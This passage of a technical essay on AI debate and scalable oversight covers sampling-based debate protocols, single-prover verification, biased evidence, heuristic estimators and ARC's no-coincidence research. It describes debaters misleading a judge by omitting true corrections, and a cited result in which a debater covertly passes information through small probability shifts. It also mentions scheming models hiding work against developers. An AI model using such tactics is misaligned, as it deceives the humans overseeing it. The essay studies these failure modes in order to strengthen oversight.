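| 5,100 | 100 | 45% | 294 |
| 5,010 | 10 | 5.7% | 2,588 |
| 5,001 | 1 | 0.6% | 9,500 |

The judge can save some work by revisiting only the households Alice lists as having an alarm, because only mistakes there can create a false majority. If she lists 5,500 and the majority is false, at least one in eleven of those is wrong, and 32 visits are enough. Alice must hand over or commit to all her records before the judge chooses, since otherwise she could correct the ones the judge is about to check.

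Honest records contain mistakes too. If 1% of Alice's entries are wrong by accident, a judge who allows no wrong entries will reject her 45% of the time. A better rule is to check 181 households and allow up to four wrong entries. This still catches a 5% error rate about 95% of the time, and it accepts records with a 1% error rate about 96% of the time.

The case with 5,001 alarms can turn into an obfuscated argument. Suppose the town's only supplier has sold exactly 5,000 alarms. Both debaters then know that Alice's total is wrong, but neither can say which record is false without visiting households. Unlike in the factoring dispute, where finding the flaw takes too much computation, here it takes too many visits, so a faster computer wouldn't help. But if Bob has an inspection report for the household with the false record, he can name the address, and one visit settles the debate.

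### Debate with random answers

The one-query debate over a full transcript works only if the source always gives the same answer to the same query. For sources whose answers vary, such as reviewers and noisy sensors, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* has a second protocol, in which the debaters argue about probabilities.

In the review of caffeine studies, for example, the program might ask a randomly chosen reviewer whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice claims that the whole program would output "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and the debate follows it step by step:

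1. Alice states the probability that the next bit of the transcript is 1.
2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each gets a number from a separate copy of the other, and they add the two and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is at most Alice's probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate and dispute the probability that Alice has just stated. The judge then samples that step many times, and Alice wins if the observed share is close enough to her figure.
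5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit decides who wins.

The debaters draw the random number together because Alice could otherwise state an honest probability of 75% and then pick whichever outcome suited her. The result is random as long as at least one debater's number is truly random.

A small error in each of many probabilities could still add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore requires the program M to be *K-Lipschitz*, a smoothness condition. If we replace the source O with any other source O′, then

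|P(M outputs 1 with O) − P(M outputs 1 with O′)| < K · D,

where D is the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities of answering 1 to any single question. A program with a low K barely reacts to small changes in the answers.

Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to answer "no" to a question, and a second source gives each of them a 0.1% chance of answering "yes". A program that asks one person at random and repeats the answer outputs "yes" 0.1% of the time with the second source, so its K is about 1. A program that asks all 1,000 and reports whether the number of yeses is odd never outputs "odd" with the first source, but does so 43% of the time with the second. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses this contrast between an average and an odd-or-even count to argue that asking for results as fragile as the odd-or-even count is almost meaningless.

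The condition also guarantees that a false claim contains an error Bob can dispute. If each of Alice's probabilities were within 1/(150K) of the truth, the program's chance of outputting 1 would be off by less than 1/150. That isn't enough to turn a chance below one third into one above two thirds, so at least one of her probabilities must be off by more than 1/(150K). The judge can't see which one, but Bob can, because the protocol assumes that both debaters can predict the source's probabilities.

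The published constants set d = 150K, rounded up. The judge takes 192 · d² · log 100 samples and accepts Alice's figure if the observed share is within 1/(4d) of it. For K = 1, with the natural logarithm, that is

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million samples,

and the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. If Alice said that 75% of reviewers would find a flaw in a certain study, the judge would have to ask 19.9 million reviewers. A simulator that takes a millisecond per run would finish in five and a half hours.

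These constants are generous. With that many samples, the typical sampling error is about a fifteenth of the tolerance, and 360,000 samples would be enough to bring it down to half the tolerance. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves the protocol correct in Lean with slightly different constants, and the 2024 paper recommends trusting the Lean version when in doubt. The number of samples doesn't depend on the program's length, but it grows with the square of K. For an argument with 100 uncertain steps that must all hold, K is 100, and the formula gives about 200 billion samples.

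The honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of debates, so the trainer has to repeat them. The honest side needs about 65 debates to have a 95% chance of winning the majority.

The tolerance also lets Alice pass the judge information about a question that isn't under debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she can do this by shifting her probabilities slightly up or down. Each shift is too small to make her lose the debate, but the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's partial remedy is to look for deviations that persist over many rounds, which requires more work from the judge.

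### One prover and no opponent

Alice could convince the judge without Bob in the smoke-alarm example, because the judge picked households at random. But Barbara and colleagues proved that no method lets her do this for every computation with a black box.

Suppose Alice claims that the number of households with a working alarm is odd. She can prove that her list contains an odd number of them, but not that the list matches the town. If the judge visits 59 households, a change at any of the other 9,941 would reverse the answer unnoticed. An opponent is most valuable in a case like this, because if Bob knew about every household, he could settle the matter by naming one wrong record.

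Chen and colleagues found two kinds of computation for which Alice is enough. One kind, which they call *ε-robust*, always gives the same output even if up to a small share ε of the source's answers is changed. Later questions may depend on earlier answers. If one wrong answer sends an interviewer to a different street, only that answer counts as an error, not the change of addresses.

Their shortest protocol for this case has three steps:

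1. Alice runs the computation, records every question and answer, and sends the judge a short hash of the whole list.
2. She gives a succinct proof that she has a list matching the hash, and that the computation asks exactly those questions and reaches her conclusion from those answers.
3. The judge picks 2/ε records at random. Alice reveals them, with evidence that they match the hash, and the judge puts the same questions to the source.

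With ε at 5%, the judge checks 40 records. If more than 5% of the records are wrong, the chance that all 40 checks miss the errors is at most 13.5%, and repeating the protocol can make that chance arbitrarily small. As in Li and colleagues' sampling debate, nobody has to know where the errors are. But Alice has to collect every record before she starts, whereas in that debate she writes down only the subclaims along one path.

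Chen and colleagues also give a version without succinct proofs that holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. It needs more queries if the questions build on each other in many stages. Alice then sends a checksum of her records for each stage at the start, so she can't switch to different records later undetected.

The robustness assumption is about the true answers, which the judge doesn't know. If 4,990 households actually have working alarms, Alice needs only eleven false records to create a majority, and 40 checks would find one of them about 4% of the time. The judge can guard against this by accepting only wide reported majorities, but then an honest Alice loses when the majority is narrow.

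The other case doesn't require robustness, but it does require a very unusual source, whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Alice commits to a polynomial G that runs through all her questions and a polynomial F that runs through the answers, and proves that the computation reaches her conclusion from them. The judge picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from Alice, and asks the source a single question, G(u). If Alice's answers are right, the source returns F(u). With 10,000 questions and a source of degree 100, a false F can match the source at no more than a million points. In a field of 2⁶⁴ elements, the judge would accept a false F at most about once in 18 trillion attempts.

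However, G(u) is a mixture of all the real questions, so no household visit can answer it. The owner of a database could compute it, because a standard method extends any table to such a polynomial, but the judge would have to trust the owner to compute the extra values. Even then, the check would show only that Alice's answers match the database, which may be wrong.

Both methods also need an agreed program that derives the conclusion from the observations. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when the judge has no description of the computation. They haven't tested the protocols in practice, and they list as an open question which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

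### Models and populations that nobody can list

Some empirical claims are about a population that nobody can list in full, such as all the future patients whose scans an image classifier will process. The judge can still draw fresh samples from that population. Estimating the classifier's error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 9,600 labelled scans, however large the classifier is.

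It is harder to confirm that no other model of the same type would do much better. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff let an untrusted prover help. They measured the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For one simple family, the number of samples the verifier needs grows roughly with the square root of the VC dimension, whereas learning a good model from scratch takes a number proportional to the dimension itself. At a dimension of 10,000, that is a factor of 100 for checking and 10,000 for learning. But they also found a family for which checking takes nearly as many samples as learning. Mutreja and Shafer later proved that no family allows better than the square root.

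Herman and Rothblum achieved a similar reduction in 2022 for claims about a distribution itself, such as how many different outcomes it has. For a million possible outcomes, a judge working alone needs on the order of 72,000 samples to estimate this number. With help from a prover who knows the distribution, the judge needs on the order of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Chen and colleagues describe a different approach to learned models, in which Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to prove each of its answers to a verifier. The model may fail to prove some true answers, but the verifier's protection against false ones doesn't depend on how good the model is on average. The approach works only for questions that already have such proofs, so it doesn't cover answers that depend on a black box.

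### What repeated checks cannot reveal

All these methods assume that the judge can ask the source again and learn something from the new answer, but much of the evidence in real disputes doesn't allow this.

The judge can't repeat a one-off event to check a claim about it. Suppose Alice claims that a fire on a ship started in the engine room, and the ship has sunk. The judge can find out how often ship fires start in engine rooms, but that doesn't settle where this one started. If Bob has a temperature log showing that the cargo hold heated up first, he knows where the flaw is and can give the judge the log. A hash of the log published at the time would prove that nobody has altered it since, though not that the sensors worked. If no log survived, neither debater can find the flaw, or even tell whether there is one. That case isn't an obfuscated argument in Barnes and Christiano's sense,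 because the debaters don't know that the conclusion is wrong. An honest debater can only give a probability, which the judge can't test by sampling the same fire again. Scoring Alice's probabilities over many different fires would show whether she is a good forecaster, but not where this fire started.

Some experiments can be repeated, but only a few times. The plan for the caffeine review admits only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks. Repeating 59 of those one after another would take nearly seven years. If Bob can predict which trial would fail on repetition, the flaw is hidden only from the judge, who can have that trial repeated with enough students to make a chance result unlikely. If neither debater can predict it, the flaw is hidden from both. Bob's choice of trial is then no better than a random one, and the chance of finding the flaw is limited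 by how many trials the judge can have repeated.

When data collection is biased, a claim can be false even if every record is true. Suppose Alice approached all 20,000 households in a larger town, and 5,500 of the 10,000 that let her in had a working alarm. If only 4,000 of the other households have one, the share for the whole town is 47.5%, and her claim that most households have one is false. The judge could revisit all 10,000 households on her list without finding an error. A random sample from a complete list of addresses would help if the judge can get into the homes that turned Alice away.

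If Alice chose the households to get the result she wanted, she knows the flaw. Bob may see it too if her transcript records how she chose them, and he can then point to the missing 10,000. But if neither debater knows how those households differ, neither can say whether the bias matters. Holland and colleagues make a related point about the debate itself, that a debater who must make only correct statements can still choose which ones to present.

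An error that all the records share is even harder to notice. Suppose the test button checks only the battery and the horn, and every alarm from the supplier has a faulty smoke sensor. All 5,500 alarms pass the button test, and they pass again when the judge returns. A single test with real smoke would probably expose the fault. If Bob has done that test, only the judge is unaware of the flaw, but if both debaters rely on the button, neither can find it or has any reason to look. Similarly, if two debaters trust a simulator with a wrong friction constant, more runs only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

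There is more hope if the source is wrong on only some questions, even if nobody knows which. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that a human judge is wrong on at most a share ε of some known range of questions. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to that share of the questions, and he can then change the judge's answer to any marked question that comes up. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such changes. The full rule would be too long to write out, so Irving suggests asking a frozen copy of Bob, separately for each question, whether it is marked. The judge can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid that.

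The guarantee also depends on which questions the error rate is measured on. A thermometer that fails below −20 °C may be wrong in only 1% of ordinary readings, but a dishonest debater can steer the argument to the coldest nights, when nearly every reading is wrong. Irving notes that the trainer can observe which questions come up in debates but must still assume the error rate on them.

Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known true answers. He also worried that the answers relevant to a particular question might be so small a share of the total that Bob could rewrite all of them. Irving replied that giving larger, more expert teams more time can sometimes produce better answers, which can be used to estimate the error rate. Otherwise, one could raise ε until the debates stop making progress on the task and then lower it a little. Irving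 conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It would set ε by how much error the debaters can handle rather than by how often the judge is wrong.

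## Heuristic estimates and the omitted consideration

Some quantities are hard to check even though checking them requires no observation. They are exactly defined, but they take too long to compute and nobody can prove much about them. For example, let N be a billion, and consider how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N. About one in a billion numbers of that size is prime, and the range contains a trillion numbers, so a reasonable estimate is 1,000. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) are confident that the true number is between 500 and 2,000, unless the primes follow some undiscovered pattern. A proof might need more computation than anyone could do.

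Their estimate is a heuristic argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the main rule behind such arguments, which is to treat two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revise the estimate. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, so if x and x + 2 are unrelated, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. With this and the other known corrections, the estimate rises by about 30%. The rule gives the same first estimate for x and x + 1, but a single correction overturns it, because one of the two is always even and so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

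Corrections can pull in different directions. Fermat's last theorem says that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers, but suppose nobody had proved it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu estimate the chance of a solution like this:

| Consideration | Estimated chance of a solution |
| --- | --- |
| Start: fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers are unrelated | 2.8% |
| No solution has 6 as the larger number on the left | 2.3% |
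| Any multiple of a solution is also a solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common at the low end of each range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Using only true facts and correct arithmetic, a debater who wanted a high figure could leave out the two corrections that lower it and arrive at about 4.4%, while one who wanted a low figure could stop at 1.4%.

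### What a machine can check

A program that turned such arguments into estimates would be a new kind of machine verifier, a heuristic estimator. It takes a formal expression and a set of arguments and returns its best guess of the expression's value. Unlike a proof checker, which rejects an incomplete proof, it always returns a number, even when given no arguments. It doesn't look for arguments itself, so the quality of its estimate depends on the ones it receives. The program would follow fixed rules, whereas Bob's probabilities in prover-estimator debate come from training.

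Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that it should have. For example, repeating an argument shouldn't change the estimate, and if someone proves that a quantity can't be negative, the estimate shouldn't be negative either. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt keeps track of the correlations that the arguments mention and sets all others to zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The arguments give a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but leave out X and Z. The estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

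1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2,

which is impossible for a square. With a covariance of 0.81 between X and Z, which they think is probably the right guess, the result is 0.42.

In this case the impossible result reveals the omission, but most omissions still produce a plausible estimate. A machine can check that each correction is true and that the estimate follows from the listed corrections, but it can't check that the list is complete. A proof has to rule out every other correlation that could matter, and a proof checker rejects any proof that fails to do so. Heuristic arguments are much easier to find because they don't have to do this.

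### Fifty true corrections

Suppose a program simulates a hospital's two power lines, and each line fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both lines fail together on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. The program contains 100 connections between the power lines. Half of them, such as a shared flood plain, each raise the estimate by a factor of 1.1. The other half, such as engineers who inspect one line whenever the other fails, each lower it by the same factor, so the effects cancel out.

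Alice wants the judge to believe that double failures are common. She presents the 50 corrections that raise the estimate, with a formal proof of each. The estimate rises by a factor of

1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117,

to about one double failure every 23 years. The checker goes through every line and finds no error, because there isn't one. The argument misleads only through what it leaves out.

Selection becomes more powerful when the corrections are smaller and more numerous:

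| Number of corrections | Factor of each | Typical combined effect if directions are random | Effect of the upward half alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.6 times | 117 times |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 2.7 times | 4 × 10²¹ times |

Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe the same effect for sums. By selecting terms, a debater can make the estimate wrong by roughly the square root of the number of terms multiplied by the sum's typical size.

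They suspect that selection causes serious trouble only for badly behaved quantities. Any large revision to the estimate for x and x + 2, for instance, would be a major discovery in number theory. They therefore hope for an estimator that, once given one good argument about such a quantity, stays close to the right value whatever other arguments anyone adds. An honest debater could then present that argument and win.

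### When an opponent can supply the rest

Bob can answer Alice by naming true corrections she left out, even if he finds no error. Each one makes the estimate more accurate. If he finds 25 of the 50 missing corrections, the estimate is 11 times too high instead of 117, and if he finds 40, it is 2.6 times too high. In the factoring dispute, his choice of block was useful only if the block contained a factor. If Alice found all 100 corrections and held back half, a copy of the same model can probably find them too.

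Equal skill isn't always enough, because each argument for one side may move the estimate further. Suppose a total has 3,000 terms, of which 1,000 are worth +2 and 2,000 are worth −1, so the true total is 0. The estimator counts any term it hasn't seen as 0. If each debater may present 500 terms, Alice adds 1,000 and Bob subtracts 500, so the estimate is +500. With 1,000 terms each, the error grows to +1,000. The error disappears only if Bob may continue alone until he has presented all his terms. Christiano, Neyman and Xu give an infinite version in which the true total is finite but a debate drives the estimate to infinity.

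Bob is in a worse position if he doesn't know the missing corrections. Suppose both debaters looked only for shared causes of failure, so neither has found the 50 corrections that lower the estimate. Both are confident from experience with similar networks that double failures are much rarer than once in 23 years, but they can't say why. Bob can say only that Alice has probably missed something. The honest debater is in the same position in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, except that here there is no false step to find, so a checker that reads every line doesn't help.

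Simulating a few million days would settle the hospital case, but sampling can't settle cases that involve very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples.

A single missing consideration can also matter more than all the known ones. The reasoning used for fourth powers predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has solutions, about three of them with numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which had a 5% chance of happening by luck. In fact there are none because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small solutions. This lowers the estimated probability of a solution from almost certain to zero. Before anyone knew this, an opponent could only have argued that the search result was a little suspicious.

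### Conditions on the estimator

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues looked for conditions that would make an estimator's errors unpredictable. Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no further information, each digit is 4.5 on average, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Proofs of all twenty digits bring it to the exact sum, 78.

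They call their first condition *iterated estimation*:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Here G is the estimator, Y is the quantity, Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a subset of Π. The condition means that when G has only Π′, its current estimate must equal its prediction of the estimate it will give once it has all of Π. If G predicted that the proof about √101 would raise its estimate above 90, its current estimate should already be higher. A second condition, *error orthogonality*, requires that G's errors also can't be predicted from its estimates of other quantities.

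Arguments that a debater picks without looking at their results shouldn't mislead such an estimator on average. But Alice can look at the results before she picks. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. If she proves only those nine, the estimate is 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, although the true sum is 78. Over many such sums, this would raise the average estimate from 90 to 115, and the estimator would still meet the condition for every set of proofs fixed in advance.

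A judge who knows how Alice selects her proofs can correct for the selection. If Alice reveals every digit of 5 or more, the other eleven must lie between 0 and 4, so the judge can expect them to average 2. The estimate becomes 60 + 22 = 82, which is close to the true value. Christiano, Neyman and Xu agree that a judge who doesn't trust the source of the arguments has to reason about how that source chose them, but say that a heuristic estimator can't do this by itself. In a debate, the judge may not know how Alice searched, and Alice has an incentive to hide it.

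The conditions are also hard to use. An estimator could meet the first one just by recognising when it is being asked about its own later estimate and repeating its present one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried a more concrete test, which looks at an estimator's average errors over many similar expressions. Take 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0. An estimator that returns 3c₂ ignores the first term, yet it is right on average and its errors are uncorrelated with its estimates. The omission shows up only when someone compares the errors with c₁, so the test can find a missing consideration only after somebody has thought of it.

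Combining several considerations is also difficult. The usual statistical method, linear regression, requires the correlation between two estimates. For one natural family of estimates, computing this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a set of yes-or-no conditions. In a second test case, regression produced an estimator that sometimes returned a negative number for a quantity that had to be positive. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues concluded that testing average errors is unlikely to lead to a good general estimator, but left open whether another way of formalising unpredictable errors would.

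### Whether every striking pattern has an explanation

Bob would benefit from knowing that a short explanation exists for any important pattern that Alice's estimate misses. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a no-coincidence principle, which holds that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives his example of the digits of π. Nobody has proved that all ten digits appear equally often, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for a bias.

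In 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the work on heuristic estimators began, turned the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs were unrelated to the inputs, about 1,024 of these inputs would give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none would is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit where none does needs an explanation. The conjecture is that there is a fast checker that accepts every such circuit when given the right short piece of advice, but that no such advice makes it accept a typical random circuit. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, with one extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

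Some evidence supports it. Eric Neyman reports that small circuits built to have the property had a very obvious structure that explained it, though small circuits are also the easiest to understand. Christiano, Neyman and Xu think mathematicians have explained most of the well-studied regularities they have noticed. One example is Chebyshev's observation in 1853 that primes leave a remainder of 3 more often than 1 when divided by 4. Explaining it seems to have taken many decades.

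That delay is a problem for debate because, even if the conjecture is true, Bob has to find the explanation before the debate ends. The conjecture also covers only extreme coincidences. Jacob Hilton of ARC points out that if roughly 1,000 possibilities can be specified in 10 bits, and each has a 1% chance, about ten should come true for no special reason. Each of the hospital's 100 connections could be an ordinary accident of this kind.

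### Facts that only a program's maker knows

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that an opponent can always find an explanation when one exists. The maker of a program may be able to scramble its code so that it behaves exactly as before but reveals almost nothing about how it works. Christiano, Neyman and Xu argue that, if a strong form of this scrambling is possible, someone who sees only the scrambled code can't prove the program always returns 1. The maker could instead have released a version that returns 0 on one secret input, and nobody else could feasibly tell the two versions apart. Testing random inputs doesn't help either, because hitting the secret input is as unlikely as guessing a very long password.

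This doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture, because the maker still has a short explanation: the original program and a record of the scrambling. A checker could repeat the scrambling and compare the results. But debate depends on what the debaters can produce, and a debater who has never seen that record can't produce the explanation.

ARC considers a similar problem for AI models in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* Suppose a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. It may predict this because a smiling person will be in the room, or because someone will tamper with the camera. ARC gives reasons to think that two such mechanisms could, in theory, be too hard to tell apart, and warns that this would be a problem for many approaches to alignment.

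### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

When ARC published its conjecture in 2025, *A computational no-coincidence principle* explained that the case for the overall research agenda rests at least partly on the conjecture, but that ARC's researchers hadn't worked on it directly for some time. That year they turned to a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling* as understanding a neural network's outputs better than random sampling allows. This goal is based on another conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which holds that if sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's internal structure can estimate it at least as well. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the project, methods that look inside the network had already beaten naive sampling in experiments, and the team then moved on to the theory of simple networks with random weights.

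A method that matched sampling would have to include any correction whose effect sampling could detect. The principle gives less assurance for events too rare to sample, where the judge has no independent figure to check an estimate against.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview, reports that the principle has led to many concrete technical problems to work on and that progress on them has clarified the larger aims. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the plan to explain neural networks and use the explanations to detect misalignment "an ambitious bet".

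One objection in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* closely resembles the problem of the missing corrections. An explanation of limited size can't cover everything a model does. It would have to cover scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, even though scheming may contribute nothing to the model's measured performance. It would also have to leave out countless details that are equally irrelevant to performance, and the critic couldn't see how to do both. A researcher who has since returned to ARC replied that ARC has much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than it had in 2025, but couldn't say whether the critic would find them more comforting.
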